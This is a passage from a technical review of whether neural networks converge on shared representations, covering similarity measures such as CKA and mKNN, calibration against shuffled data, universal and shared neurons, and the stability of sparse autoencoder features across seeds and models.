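Huh and colleagues proposed three reasons to expect representations to converge. First, a model that must do many tasks has fewer suitable representations to choose from than a model that must do one. Second, a larger model is more likely to find the best representation, if a best one exists. Third, deep networks tend towards simple solutions, and Huh and colleagues expected this tendency to grow with size. They did not run experiments that separate these three causes.

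The paper also contains a mathematical argument. It imagines a world made of discrete events, in which each kind of sensor assigns exactly one observation to each event and never gives two events the same observation. A learner then practises telling observations that occur close together in time from pairs drawn at random. Under suitable conditions, its best representation f satisfies

f(a)·f(b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))] + constant.

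The logarithm is the pointwise mutual information of a and b, which measures how much more often they occur together than they would by chance. Renaming the events does not change these probabilities, so a learner trained only on images and one trained only on text end up with the same table of dot products.

Much of this conclusion is built into the assumption about sensors. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that separately trained models align, but objects that one-to-one sensors make the table identical in every modality from the outset. It adds that a statistical model of reality, as Huh and colleagues use the term, is not itself a representation, so representations could not converge to it. Huh and colleagues acknowledged that real sensors lose information and that no picture easily conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech". They suggested that the amount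 of information two inputs share limits how closely their representations can align, and found that more detailed captions raised the alignment scores.

### How size inflates the scores

A trend towards higher similarity in larger models is evidence of convergence only if size alone does not raise the scores. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, February 2026) showed that size alone does raise them, in two ways.

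One is width. Suppose that X and Y contain independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. The true covariance between any column of X and any column of Y is zero, but in a finite sample the measured covariance is rarely exactly zero, and its square averages 1/(n − 1). There are d_x × d_y such pairs of columns, so the sum of the squares, which is the numerator of CKA, averages

d_x d_y / (n − 1).

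After division by its denominator, CKA has a null baseline of order d/n for representations of width d on n inputs. If both representations have the same width, the baseline is roughly d/(n + d). On 1,024 inputs, two unrelated random representations would score about 0.43 at a width of 768 and about 0.80 at a width of 4,096. Real activations vary mostly along a few directions, which lowers the baseline by an amount that differs between models.

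The inflation persists when the representations have some real similarity. Gröger and colleagues proved this for a simple case in which two representations share part of their signal. If their true CKA is 0.25 and the number of inputs stays fixed, the measured CKA approaches 1 as the representations get wider.

mKNN largely escapes this problem. If two unrelated models each pick k neighbours from the n − 1 other inputs, the lists have k²/(n − 1) members in common on average. Dividing by k gives a baseline of k/(n − 1), which does not depend on width. For k = 10 and n = 1,024 it is 10/1,023, or just under 0.01. The 0.16 that Huh and colleagues reported was thus about 16 times what chance gives for one pair of layers.

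Depth inflates the scores as well. Researchers seldom know which layers of two models correspond, so they often compare every layer of one with every layer of the other and report the highest score. For a 28-layer and a 32-layer model, this means 896 comparisons. If the chance scores were independent and normally distributed, the highest of 896 would be about three standard deviations above their mean. The real effect is smaller because neighbouring layers resemble one another, but it still grows with the number of pairs. Larger models are usually both wider and deeper, so both effects tend to raise scores as models grow, which is also what the hypothesis predicts.

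### Calibrating against shuffled pairs

Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by measuring what the whole procedure yields once the correspondence between inputs has been destroyed. To compare two models at their best-matching layers:

1. Compute the similarity for every pair of layers and take the highest value, T.
2. Shuffle the rows of the second model, so that each picture, for example, is paired with the wrong caption. Use the same shuffle for all of that model's layers.
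3. Recompute all the layer pairs and take the highest value again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with K different shuffles. Gröger and colleagues used between 200 and 500.
5. Sort the K shuffled values together with T. The threshold τ is the value at position 0.95 × (K + 1), rounded up. With 200 shuffles this is the 191st of 201 values.
6. Report (T − τ)/(1 − τ), or zero if T does not exceed τ.

A perfect match still scores 1, and any similarity that shuffled data would commonly produce scores 0. For example, if the best CKA were 0.60 and the threshold 0.45, the calibrated score would be 0.27. One can also compute a p-value by counting the shuffled values that are at least as high as T, adding one, and dividing by K + 1.

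The search for the best layer has to be repeated within each shuffle, because Gröger and colleagues found that calibrating each pair of layers separately and then taking the highest result still favoured deeper models. The method also assumes that the inputs are interchangeable, so if many of them are frames from the same few videos, the shuffling has to account for those groups.

Gröger and colleagues then repeated the comparison of vision and language models on 1,024 captioned Wikipedia pictures, using 12 language models and 17 vision models, which make 204 pairs. The table gives the correlation between a language model's capability and its similarity to the vision models.

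| Measure | Correlation before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA with an RBF kernel | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| CKA with a standard bias correction | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes (fit after the best rotation; 48 pairs only) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| mKNN, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| mKNN, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

Calibration left the trend in mKNN almost unchanged but shrank the trends in measures of overall geometry by roughly half or more. Gröger and colleagues interpret the calibrated CKA scores as showing no systematic increase with model size. A correlation of 0.45 may still reflect some increase, but the bias-corrected version of CKA, which removes the width effect differently, supports their interpretation.

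Calibration removed the trend, but some similarity remained. All 204 pairs scored above chance at the 5% level on both kinds of measure. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), a philosophical critique, suggests that the apparent alignment may partly reflect random or spurious correlations. These scores show that chance cannot be the whole explanation. However, shuffling does not rule out correlations that are real but superficial, such as both models grouping items by some incidental property of Wikipedia articles.

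Gröger and colleagues also tested whether the models agreed on distances between close neighbours. When they made the RBF kernel so narrow that only very close pairs counted, calibrated CKA fell to about zero. They concluded that models increasingly agree on which inputs are neighbours, but not on how near those neighbours are. They called this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis and presented it as a weaker form of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, since matching the whole geometry would imply matching neighbourhoods too.

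### Local or global, relations or distances

mKNN and CKA differ in two respects at once. mKNN looks only at close neighbours and disregards distances, whereas CKA covers all pairs of inputs and depends on the size of their dot products. In September 2026, You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, argued that the contrast Gröger and colleagues found could therefore come from either difference. They set up a two-by-two comparison, with local or global scale on one side and relations or distances on the other.

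Their global counterpart to mKNN uses a minimum spanning tree, which is the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs. To build one, go through the pairs of inputs from the closest to the most distant, and link each pair unless a chain of earlier links already connects it. The result always has n − 1 links. The spanning-tree overlap is the share of links that two models have in common:

overlap(X, Y) = |T_X ∩ T_Y| / (n − 1),

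where T_X and T_Y are the two sets of links. Unrelated models would share a fraction 2/n on average, or about 0.002 for 1,024 inputs. In the landmark example, both trees link the two landmarks within each city, but the two links between cities differ, so the overlap is 3/5.

To bring in distances, You and colleagues kept the same neighbours and links but gave each shared one a weight of

exp(−|log D_X − log D_Y| / t),

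where D_X and D_Y are its lengths in the two models, after rescaling each model's distances to a common range. A smaller t demands closer agreement. A link that is 10% longer in one model counts as 0.91 of a link at t = 1, as 0.39 at t = 0.1, and as almost nothing at t = 0.01.

They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models, again with 1,024 pictures and captions, and calibrated every score by shuffling.

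| Agreement required | Score kept, local | Score kept, global | Correlation with language-model size, local | Correlation with language-model size, global |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relations only | 100% | 100% | 0.91 | 0.77 |
| Distances, t = 1 | 85.6% | 83.0% | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| Distances, t = 0.1 | 39.2% | 34.9% | 0.38 | 0.39 |
| Distances, t = 0.01 | 5.8% | 5.5% | 0.27 | 0.35 |

Without any requirement on distances, all 204 pairs scored above chance at both the local and global scales, and larger models generally matched better. So the agreement on relations extends to the links that connect the whole set of inputs. As the requirement on distances became stricter, the scores fell at nearly the same rate at both scales.

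The scores fall partly because a smaller t penalises every mismatch more. The weakening correlation with model size is more informative. These are rank correlations, which would not change if every score shrank by the same factor, and You and colleagues found the weakening statistically significant for both language and vision models. Local and global results did differ under the strictest requirement, t = 0.0001, where 90% of pairs still scored above chance locally but only 40% did globally. The overall pattern held when they replaced distance with cosine similarity, and also for 143 pairs of video and language models.

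This is good evidence that the distinction between relations and distances matters more than Gröger and colleagues' distinction between local and global, but weaker evidence of shared global structure. The tree always includes the link from each input to its nearest neighbour, and these links make up at least half of it. Tree overlap and mKNN are therefore bound to be related, which helps explain their rank correlation of 0.97 across the 204 pairs. You and colleagues acknowledge that individual links can be short and that the tree captures only one form of global structure. Comparing only the long links between clusters would be a sharper test.

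### What happens with millions of inputs

In a set of 1,024 varied Wikipedia pictures, the nearest neighbours of a photograph of a car may be the few other vehicles, so two models can agree because the set contains no closer matches. With millions of pictures, the nearest neighbour might be a car in the same pose for a vision model, and a caption about the same make of car for a language model.

In *Back into Plato's Cave*, first released in April 2026, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues tested the effect of enlarging the gallery, the collection from which the models could pick neighbours. They kept the same 1,024 pictures and captions as queries but, after removing near-duplicates, enlarged the gallery to one million Wikipedia items and then to 15 million items from the wider web. The main comparison was between DINOv2, a vision model trained on images without labels, and the language model OpenLLaMA-3B.

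With k = 10, mKNN fell from 0.135 on the original gallery to 0.008 on the largest. With k = 1, it fell from 0.058 to 0.001. It still fell with the best layers chosen again at each gallery size up to one million, with other models, and with captions of about 500 words.

Agreement should fall if picking the same neighbour gets harder with more candidates, so it is crucial to compare models that take the same kind of input. The 3B and 13B versions of OpenLLaMA agreed on the single nearest caption for about 60% of queries at every gallery size up to one million. Two sizes of DINOv2 agreed on the nearest neighbour for between 35% and 45% of queries. Agreement between models with the same kind of input fell by at most a factor of two, while agreement between vision and language models fell about fiftyfold.

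When Koepke and colleagues instead set k to 1% of the gallery, the agreement between vision and language stayed level as the gallery grew. They conclude that the two kinds of model share broad categories but arrange the details differently. Gröger and colleagues used ten neighbours out of 1,024, which is also about 1%, so the "local" agreement they found is coarse by this standard. The same limit applies to the spanning trees, which You and colleagues built from only 1,024 inputs.

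With 15 million candidates, a score of 0.008 is still thousands of times above chance, which shows that the models share something. But identical representations would agree at every level of detail, so the low score counts against the claim that vision and language models are arriving at the *same* representation.

mKNN can also fall for reasons unrelated to the models. In a separate test, Koepke and colleagues paired each caption with up to 12 generated images. The vision model's neighbour lists filled up with images made from the same caption, and mKNN dropped from 0.119 to 0.012. On the same data, CKA stayed between 0.63 and 0.66. A change in mKNN between two datasets may therefore reflect how densely each one covers its subject.

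A weakness of CKA is that a high score can rest on a few broad distinctions, as Koepke and colleagues showed on ImageNet pictures with long captions. They compared CKA with representational similarity analysis (RSA), the rank correlation between two models' lists of distances for all pairs of inputs. Agreement between vision and language models reached 83–92% of the agreement between vision models on CKA, but only 51–58% on RSA. Three directions in each model accounted for 80% of the CKA score. With only those three directions, RSA was 0.75, and adding all the others lowered it to 0.55.

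Their evidence on fine detail is more mixed than their conclusion suggests. When they calculated RSA separately within each ImageNet class, the agreement between vision and language models was 77–85% of the agreement between vision models. So the two kinds of model arrange the pictures within a class fairly similarly, even though they seldom pick the same nearest neighbour out of millions.

Koepke and colleagues also checked whether the original trend continued. They fitted a line to the 19 language models that Huh and colleagues had used and applied it to 36 others, the newest from 2025. The trend partly held on two measures closely tied to predicting text, but on four tests of reasoning and knowledge, the line predicted the other models' alignment less accurately than their average would have. The vision models stayed the same throughout, so the levelling-off may reflect a limit in those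 models, and the result does not show what would happen if both kinds of model improved together.

### What "similar representations" now means

After these corrections, saying that two models have similar representations can reasonably mean that they agree more than shuffled data would on which inputs in a given set belong together. It should not imply that the distances between inputs match. The claim also needs to specify a level of detail, because matching the ten nearest neighbours among a thousand inputs is a very different test from matching them among ten million.

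Universality mainly concerns models trained on the same kind of input, and the representations of such models agree in fine detail. The OpenLLaMA result comes from two models of one family, but Koepke and colleagues found that six language models from different families ordered captions within a class almost identically, with an RSA of 0.94 to 0.98. Between images and text, the evidence supports shared categories and a partly shared order within them.

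A usable, checkable version of the claim might be: "On 10,000 Python functions, the best-matching layers of these two models share at least 40% of each function's ten nearest neighbours, and less than 1% when the functions are shuffled." This score would not show which properties of the functions make them neighbours. If the collection mixed short and long functions, length alone might account for much of the score.

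## Comparing what is represented: matching neurons and features

To find out which properties two networks share, researchers compare the networks' parts one at a time. For example, they check whether a neuron that responds to year numbers in one model has a counterpart in the other.

### The matching procedure

Researchers run both networks on the same text and record how active each unit is at every token. A unit can be a neuron or an entry in an SAE's dictionary. For unit i in the first network and unit j in the second, they compute the Pearson correlation

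ρ(i, j) = mean[(u_i − μ_i)(v_j − μ_j)] / (σ_i σ_j),

where u_i and v_j are the two units' activities at a token, and μ and σ are their means and standard deviations over all tokens. The correlation ignores how the units are numbered and how strongly they respond overall. If the search covers every layer, it also finds counterparts that sit at a different depth, which Li and colleagues' early comparison would have missed.

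The next step is to pair the units, and the number of matches depends on the pairing rule. Suppose model A has two neurons for the word "Paris", which correlate at 0.9 and 0.8 with the only such neuron in model B. If each neuron in A is paired with its best match in B, both have a counterpart. If the two neurons in a pair must be each other's best match, only the first has one, because it correlates more strongly with B's neuron. The Hungarian algorithm instead finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. It would pair A's second neuron with an unrelated one, and a threshold would then have to remove that pair. The result is usually the share of units with a partner above the threshold.

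As with whole layers, the comparison needs a null baseline that repeats the search for the best match.

### Universal neurons in GPT-2

In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) compared neurons across five GPT-2 models trained from different random seeds. For each neuron, they searched each of the other four models for the neuron whose activations correlated most strongly with its own over 100 million tokens of text. As a baseline, they repeated the search after replacing the neurons in each layer of the other model with random mixtures of those neurons. A neuron's excess correlation is its best correlation with a real neuron minus its best correlation with a mixture, averaged over the other four models. They called a neuron universal if its excess correlation was above 0.5.

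Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in GPT-2 medium (about 1.3%) qualified. The share was almost the same in Pythia-160M, but it was 4.2% in GPT-2 small. A neuron with a close counterpart in one of the other models usually had one in all of them.

Gurnee and colleagues acknowledged that there is no principled way to choose the threshold, and the share of neurons counted as universal depends heavily on it. In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) ran a similar comparison on five copies of GPT-2 small, three quarters of the way through training. They counted 11.3% of neurons as universal at a threshold of 0.4, 5.7% at 0.5 and 2.4% at 0.6. More than 80% of the neurons that were universal at one checkpoint remained so at the next.

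GPT-2 models may still have much content in common despite these small shares, because the baseline favours features whose counterpart in the other model is a single neuron. If the other model spreads the same feature over several neurons, a random mixture of neurons may match it about as well as any single neuron does, and the feature will not count. The shares can also overstate how many features the models have in common, since Gurnee and colleagues found many near-duplicate neurons, including 105 that respond to the marker at the beginning of a text.

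Most universal neurons had a clear interpretation. The most common kind responded to one particular word or part of a word. Others responded to a particular letter of the alphabet (18 of the 26 letters had at least one such neuron), to a comma as the previous token, to the token's position in the text, or to topics such as places in Canada.

The team also examined output weights to work out how some neurons affect the model's prediction. Some raise the probability of a set of related tokens, such as the years from 1700 to 2050, and others lower it. Neurons that raise probabilities become more common from about halfway through the network, but neurons that lower them dominate at the very end. The team found this pattern in all five copies of GPT-2 medium and in larger Pythia models.

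One neuron in the last layer of GPT-2 medium had large output weights but hardly favoured any token over another. Fixing its activity at higher values increased the length of the residual stream vector. The final normalisation then shrank everything else in the stream, which flattened the model's next-token probabilities. GPT-2 small contained a similar neuron and another with the opposite effect.

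### How the shared population changes with size

The gap between GPT-2 small and medium suggested that universal neurons become rarer as models grow, but two sizes are too few to establish a trend. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) tested this on language models from about 100 million to 30 billion parameters and on vision models of up to 5 billion. They counted "Rosetta neurons", pairs of neurons in two models that are each other's best match. When two language models split text into different tokens, the team averaged activity over the spans of text between the token boundaries that both models share.

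Most comparisons were between models from different families, such as Pythia and OPT. The cleanest evidence comes from pairs of Pythia models with the same size and training recipe but different seeds. The percentages below are calculated from the counts that Dravid and colleagues report.

| Model size | Neurons per model | Matches before training | Matches after training | Share after training |
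|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 3,072 | 51 | 517 | 16.8% |
| 31 million | 6,144 | 101 | 778 | 12.7% |
| 70 million | 12,288 | 143 | 1,535 | 12.5% |
| 160 million | 36,864 | 97 | 3,156 | 8.6% |
| 410 million | 98,304 | 106 | 5,178 | 5.3% |

The number of matches grows roughly as N^0.68, where N is the number of neurons. Ten times as many neurons give about 4.8 times as many matches, so the share of neurons that match falls by about half. The exponents were between about 0.5 and 0.7 across model families and in vision models. The trend did not appear in untrained networks, or in trained networks whose activities had been shuffled so that the tokens no longer corresponded.

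The two larger sizes had more matches early in training than at the end. After 1,000 steps, the 410-million-parameter models shared 9,770 neurons, almost twice the final number. Each size had only one pair of seeds, so it is hard to know how reliable this pattern is.

The 8.6% for Pythia-160M is nearly seven times the 1.26% that Gurnee and colleagues found for the same architecture. The Rosetta rule sets no minimum correlation, so it accepts weaker matches. The trend with model size is more informative than the percentages themselves, and it persisted when Dravid and colleagues relaxed the rule to accept pairs in which each neuron is among the other's top few matches.

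They explain the trend by assuming that a network has more features to represent than neurons to put them in. Features differ in importance, and the feature of rank r has importance r^{−β}, with β greater than 1. Let s_r measure how cleanly a single neuron isolates that feature. The network's problem is then to maximise

Σ_r r^{−β} log(1 + s_r), subject to Σ_r s_r ≤ κN,

where κ is a constant, so the capacity for isolating features is proportional to the number of neurons. At the optimum, a little extra capacity is worth the same wherever it goes, which gives

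s_r = (r₀/r)^β − 1

for features up to some rank r₀, and zero for the rest. Adding these up, the total grows as r₀^β. It has to equal κN, so r₀ grows as N^{1/β}, more slowly than N. Two networks trained on similar data should isolate the same important features, while they mix the remaining ones in ways that differ from run to run. Only the isolated features produce matching neurons.

An exponent of 0.68 corresponds to β of about 1.5. But any exponent between 0 and 1 would correspond to some value of β, so the fit is only weak support for the theory. The theory also predicts that shared neurons become more selective as networks grow while other neurons do not, which is a better test.

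To measure selectivity in language models, Dravid and colleagues checked whether a neuron's output weights strongly affect a few tokens and barely affect the rest. Rosetta neurons became more selective as models grew, while the selectivity of other neurons stayed near zero. For vision models, they used GPT-5.4 to assess whether the images that activated each neuron most shared a single feature. The proportion of neurons whose images did so rose with model size for Rosetta neurons and fell for the others. Matching favours selective neurons at any model size, because a neuron that mixes features in its own way is unlikely to match one in another model. The evidence for the theory is therefore that the gap between Rosetta neurons and the others widens as models grow.

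Shared neurons in the larger Pythia models also responded more often to code and mathematics. One shared neuron in Pythia-6.9B distinguished JavaScript from functions in five other programming languages with an F1 score of 0.98. The researchers had chosen it beforehand, using separate text, as the strongest candidate among the shared neurons. A non-shared neuron chosen by the same rule from the same layer scored 0.09, little better than chance.

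Dravid and colleagues tested whether a model depends on its shared neurons, which matching alone does not show. They set to zero the 2,672 of Pythia-160M's 36,864 neurons that have a match in GPT-2, and the model became much worse at predicting text. Removing the same number of other neurons from each layer did far less damage in five random draws.

The control on Pythia is better than the one in Nandan and colleagues' ablation, which removed the universal neurons and then all the others. They report that removing all the others had minimal effect, which is hard to believe because it would mean that GPT-2 can do without about 94% of its MLP neurons. But the Pythia control still leaves another explanation open. Gurnee and colleagues found that universal neurons tend to have unusually large weights, and removing such neurons may do more harm whether or not another model shares them. A control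 group matched for weight size would help to separate the effect of large weights from that of universality.

The vision model DINOv3 is an exception to the trend. Larger versions did not clearly have more shared neurons, although larger versions of its predecessor, DINOv2, did. Dravid and colleagues suspect the cause is a change in the training procedure that pushes DINOv3's intermediate representations to keep certain statistics from earlier in training.

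### Matching SAE features between language models

Most neurons respond to several unrelated things, so many researchers match SAE features instead. Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, did this for eight pairs of models, including two sizes of Pythia and two of Gemma 2. They paired each feature in one model's SAE with the feature in the other's that had the most correlated activity. They then discarded three kinds of pair:

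- pairs whose strongest activations fell on spaces, punctuation, line breaks or padding
- pairs with no word in common among the five tokens that activated each feature most
- pairs in which several features had chosen the same partner

This typically left about 20% of the pairs, with a range of 10% to 30%. For two versions of Llama 3, it left 7%.

Lan and colleagues then tested whether the remaining pairs of features are arranged the same way in both models. They applied SVCCA and RSA to the features' decoder vectors, which are the directions the features add to the reconstructed activation, so each row of the tables was a feature instead of an input. For layer 11 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 21 of Gemma-2-9B, SVCCA gave 0.70, compared with 0.009 when they paired the same features at random. RSA gave 0.195, compared with 0.0004. Both scores are far above chance, but the lower RSA score means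 the distances between features agree only loosely. The Llama pair reached 0.3 on SVCCA.

Some groups of related features matched well. The 24 paired features for emotions in two Pythia models scored 0.83, against 0.15 for random pairings. Features for countries scored 0.72 in the same models, but only 0.39 in two Gemma models, which was not significantly above the 0.17 for random pairings.

Lan and colleagues paired features by their activity but computed the score from decoder vectors, so the result is not circular. However, it applies only to the minority of features that survived the filters. The text sample was also small, at 10,000 to 30,000 tokens, so a feature that fires on one token in 10,000 would have appeared three times at most. They report that their results did not change drastically with other datasets or amounts of text.

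Some of the other 80% of features may also exist in both models. Some of those pairs failed because they concerned punctuation, and others because two features matched the same partner. The second SAE may also have missed some features that the second model represents.

### Two SAEs on the same model

Neurons are part of the network, whereas SAE features come from a second round of training with its own random seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, measured how much that seed matters by training pairs of SAEs on the same activations, in the same order, and changing only the seed.

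For each feature, an SAE has a decoder vector and an encoder vector, which detects the feature. Paulo and Belrose matched the encoder vectors and the decoder vectors separately with the Hungarian algorithm. They counted a feature as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both. In an MLP block of Pythia-160M, with about 33,000 features per SAE, 42% were shared, compared with only 30% in an MLP block of Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features per SAE.

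The share of features unique to one SAE fell slowly as more SAEs were trained. With nine SAEs trained on the Pythia activations, about 35% of the features in a typical SAE still appeared in none of the other eight. Overlap between SAEs was lower for larger dictionaries and increased with longer training.

Many of the unmatched features were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model given that description could predict quite accurately where the feature would fire. Yet its cosine similarity with its assigned match in the other SAE was only 0.10. A feature with a convincing interpretation may therefore not appear in a second SAE, even one trained on the same model.

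Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, studied this variation in more detail by training 96 SAEs, each with 16,384 features, on the activations at layer 7 of GPT-2. For every feature in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs had a feature with a similar decoder vector (a cosine similarity of at least 0.7). The average feature reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs.

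Features varied widely around this average. About 52% were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. The remaining 38% lay in between. With more training, the unstable share fell at first, then levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

The mean reappearance rate equals the share of features that a typical pair of SAEs would have in common, so the 75% is comparable with Paulo and Belrose's 30% and 42%. The gap between the studies has several possible sources. Gerasimov and colleagues used smaller dictionaries and the residual stream, and they required only the decoder vectors to match. The type of SAE makes a difference too, as their results on GPT-2 show:

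| SAE type | Features active per token | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a sparsity penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 60.2% | 3.8% |

A TopK SAE, the type in the main experiment, keeps only a fixed number of the most active features at each token. A ReLU SAE has no fixed number but is trained with a penalty on feature activity, and a JumpReLU SAE learns a separate threshold for each feature. Variance explained, a measure of reconstruction accuracy, is 1 minus the ratio of the squared reconstruction error to the variance of the activations. The ReLU SAE was the most stable but reconstructed the activations least well. JumpReLU matched the best TopK reconstruction with fewer unstable features, so reconstruction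 accuracy alone does not explain the instability.

### What the unstable features are

Gerasimov and colleagues tested how much stable and unstable features matter by masking them, which means setting them to zero before the SAE reconstructs the activations. Unstable features fire less often (on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for stable ones), so the researchers masked four unstable features for every stable one to remove about the same total activity. Masking stable features still damaged the reconstruction far more. It also harmed GPT-2's predictions more when the researchers put the reconstruction back into the model.

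Stable and unstable features also respond to different things. Automatic descriptions used the word "substring" for 39% of unstable features and 11% of stable ones, and the word "phrase" for 4% of unstable features and 32% of stable ones. Many of the features that one SAE finds and another misses therefore respond to fragments of spelling.

The unstable features still have some structure. Their decoder vectors have an effective dimension of about 60% of the space, compared with 80% for the stable features. The main directions spanned by one SAE's unstable features also account for another SAE's unstable features nearly as well as they account for the first SAE's. Different SAEs thus seem to divide roughly the same region in different ways, as Li and colleagues found for groups of neurons.

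Gerasimov and colleagues showed how this can happen using artificial activations generated from 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty of the features pointed in unrelated directions, while the other 20 all lay in one plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost every time, but a feature found in the plane reappeared in another SAE only about a quarter of the time. With 20 directions in two dimensions, many different sets of vectors reconstruct the data about equally well. The researchers note that this may not explain every unstable feature in a real model. The real region is also much less confined than a plane. Any two subspaces that each cover 60% of the dimensions overlap considerably, so the close agreement along the main directions is stronger evidence than the total overlap.

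They also trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. The share of stable features fell sharply, although automatic descriptions of the features could still score well. Checking whether features reappear across seeds is therefore useful even when interpretability scores are high.

### The ceiling on agreement between models

Even if two models represented exactly the same features, SAEs trained on them would find somewhat different selections, just as two SAEs trained on one model do. Overlap between models should therefore be judged against overlap within one model. If two SAEs of a given kind share 75% of their features when trained on the same model, then about 75% is the most to expect when they are trained on different models.

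Without the within-model ceiling, a match rate of 24% between two models' SAE features could mean close agreement or considerable disagreement. If the ceiling is 30%, as in the Llama experiment, the models share about 80% of what the method could have detected. If it is 75%, they share about a third.

The ceiling has to be measured with the same kind of SAE, dictionary size, training and matching rule as the comparison between models, because each of these changes it. The matching rule is easy to overlook, since researchers can compare decoder vectors directly within one model but usually correlate activity between models, where directions need not correspond. A fair ceiling for Lan and colleagues' matches would need several SAEs per model, with their features paired by correlation and put through the same filters.

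This ceiling applies only to independently trained SAEs. Paulo and Belrose learned from the developers of Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs, that every SAE in it started from the same seed. They suspect that this explains some earlier success in matching features between neighbouring layers of one model. Agreement that comes from a shared seed is weak evidence of what the models represent.

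Comparing only features that recur across SAEs trained on the same model would raise the ceiling on how well two models' features can match. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled features from several SAEs, removed duplicates and built a new SAE from those with the highest reappearance rates. After brief further training, it explained almost as much variance as an ordinary SAE. Comparing two such dictionaries would depend less on which features each SAE happened to find, but it would leave out features that a model uses but SAEs find only occasionally.

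### Do features agree up to a rotation?

*Features of SAEs are universal* (McCann, 2026), a LessWrong post, makes the more optimistic claim that separately trained models have the same SAE features, but in different directions. It bases this claim on the rotation of the residual stream that the accompanying paper, *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, proposes.

The test applies an SAE trained on one model to the activations of another. McCann used nine Pythia-70m models and a transformer with 104,000 parameters that checks whether brackets match. From the second block of Pythia onwards, the variance explained was negative, which means that the transferred SAE did worse than always predicting the average activation. McCann then fitted a rotation. If X and Y hold the two models' activations on the same text, this is the matrix R that minimises

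‖YR − X‖, subject to RᵀR = I.

After rotation, the same SAE explained 85% to 99% of the variance in Pythia. The fitted rotations looked random. Their average distance from the identity matrix was 31.99, and the expected distance for a random rotation in Pythia's 512 dimensions is √(2 × 512) = 32.

A random orientation is plausible because little in a transformer's design fixes the orientation of the residual stream. Nelson and colleagues also found that a rotation aligned two Pythia models almost as well as the best linear map. If the claim holds, comparing decoder vectors between models is meaningless without first fitting the rotation, but a single fit would let researchers compare every feature.

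However, the reconstruction scores are weaker evidence that the *features* match than they appear. McCann gave the SAEs random Gaussian noise with the same mean and covariance as the real activations, and they explained 94% to 98% of its variance. This noise contains no features beyond the correlations between dimensions. A rotation that only aligned those correlations in two models could therefore restore a high score, even if the models represented different things. Showing that the models share features would require showing that the same SAE entries fire on the same tokens after the rotation.

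Another result fits poorly with the claim that a random rotation separates the models. McCann reports that, before any rotation, the average feature in one Pythia model's SAE had a counterpart in another's with a cosine similarity of 0.91 to 0.93. A random rotation should separate the decoder vectors too, and among 16,000 random directions in 512 dimensions, the closest to any given one typically has a cosine similarity of only about 0.18. The post contains no explanation for the high similarity. The SAEs may all have started from the same random dictionary and changed little during training, in which case their decoder vectors would match regardless of what the models had learned. Repeating the comparison with a different random seed for each SAE would test this.

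Both models are also small, and the main version of the bracket model used the same fixed input and output weights for every seed. McCann says the claim would be false if an SAE transferred no better after rotation than before in models with more than 10 billion parameters. That is a lenient test, because the rotations that the fit can choose include one that leaves the activations unchanged.

The claim is compatible with the existence of universal neurons because it concerns the residual stream, not the hidden layers of MLP blocks, which lack that rotational freedom. It also does not affect matching by correlated activity, which does not compare directions. A rotation cannot explain why two SAEs trained on one model disagree, because both read identical activations, so the ceiling on agreement does not change.

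## What agreement on a few features can and cannot show

Suppose researchers find that ten features of one language model, such as features for years, emotions and French landmarks, all have counterparts in a second model, and conclude that the two models are alike inside. This follows only if the ten features are typical of the rest, the matches don't come from chance, the text or the matching method, and each feature does the same job as its counterpart. Any of these assumptions can fail while the others hold.

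### From ten features to the whole model

If a share p of the first model's features have counterparts in the second, ten features drawn at random will all have counterparts with probability p^10. That probability is below 5% when p is below 0.05^(1/10), or about 0.74. Ten matches out of ten therefore imply, with 95% confidence, that at least about 74% of the features match. Raising this lower bound to 95% takes 59 matches out of 59.

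No such bound exists if the researchers chose the ten features because they were easy to interpret or already well known. The result would be the same even if those ten were the only matching features in a dictionary of 16,384 (0.06%).

*SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) trained one feature dictionary jointly on four language models with about a billion parameters each. To find examples of shared features, it started from 13 families of concepts reported in earlier interpretability papers and kept a feature only if it responded to its concept in all four models. Most candidates failed this test. The six features displayed in the paper agree across the models because they were selected for agreement, so they show that shared features exist but not how common they are.

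The most striking features may also have less effect on the model's behaviour. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) studied ten SAE features that respond to people's names. The three most selective, for Sid, Eve and Adam, had the three smallest effects when ablated, and the correlation between selectivity and effect was −0.56. With only ten features, a correlation that strong would arise by chance about one time in eleven, so this is weak evidence.

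A study of 16,384 features in two models covers only one pair of models, so comparing more features in that pair does not help with a claim about models in general. Even if the pair were drawn at random, the same formula with one success in one trial gives a lower bound of 5% on the share of pairs that would agree.

### Matches that arise by chance

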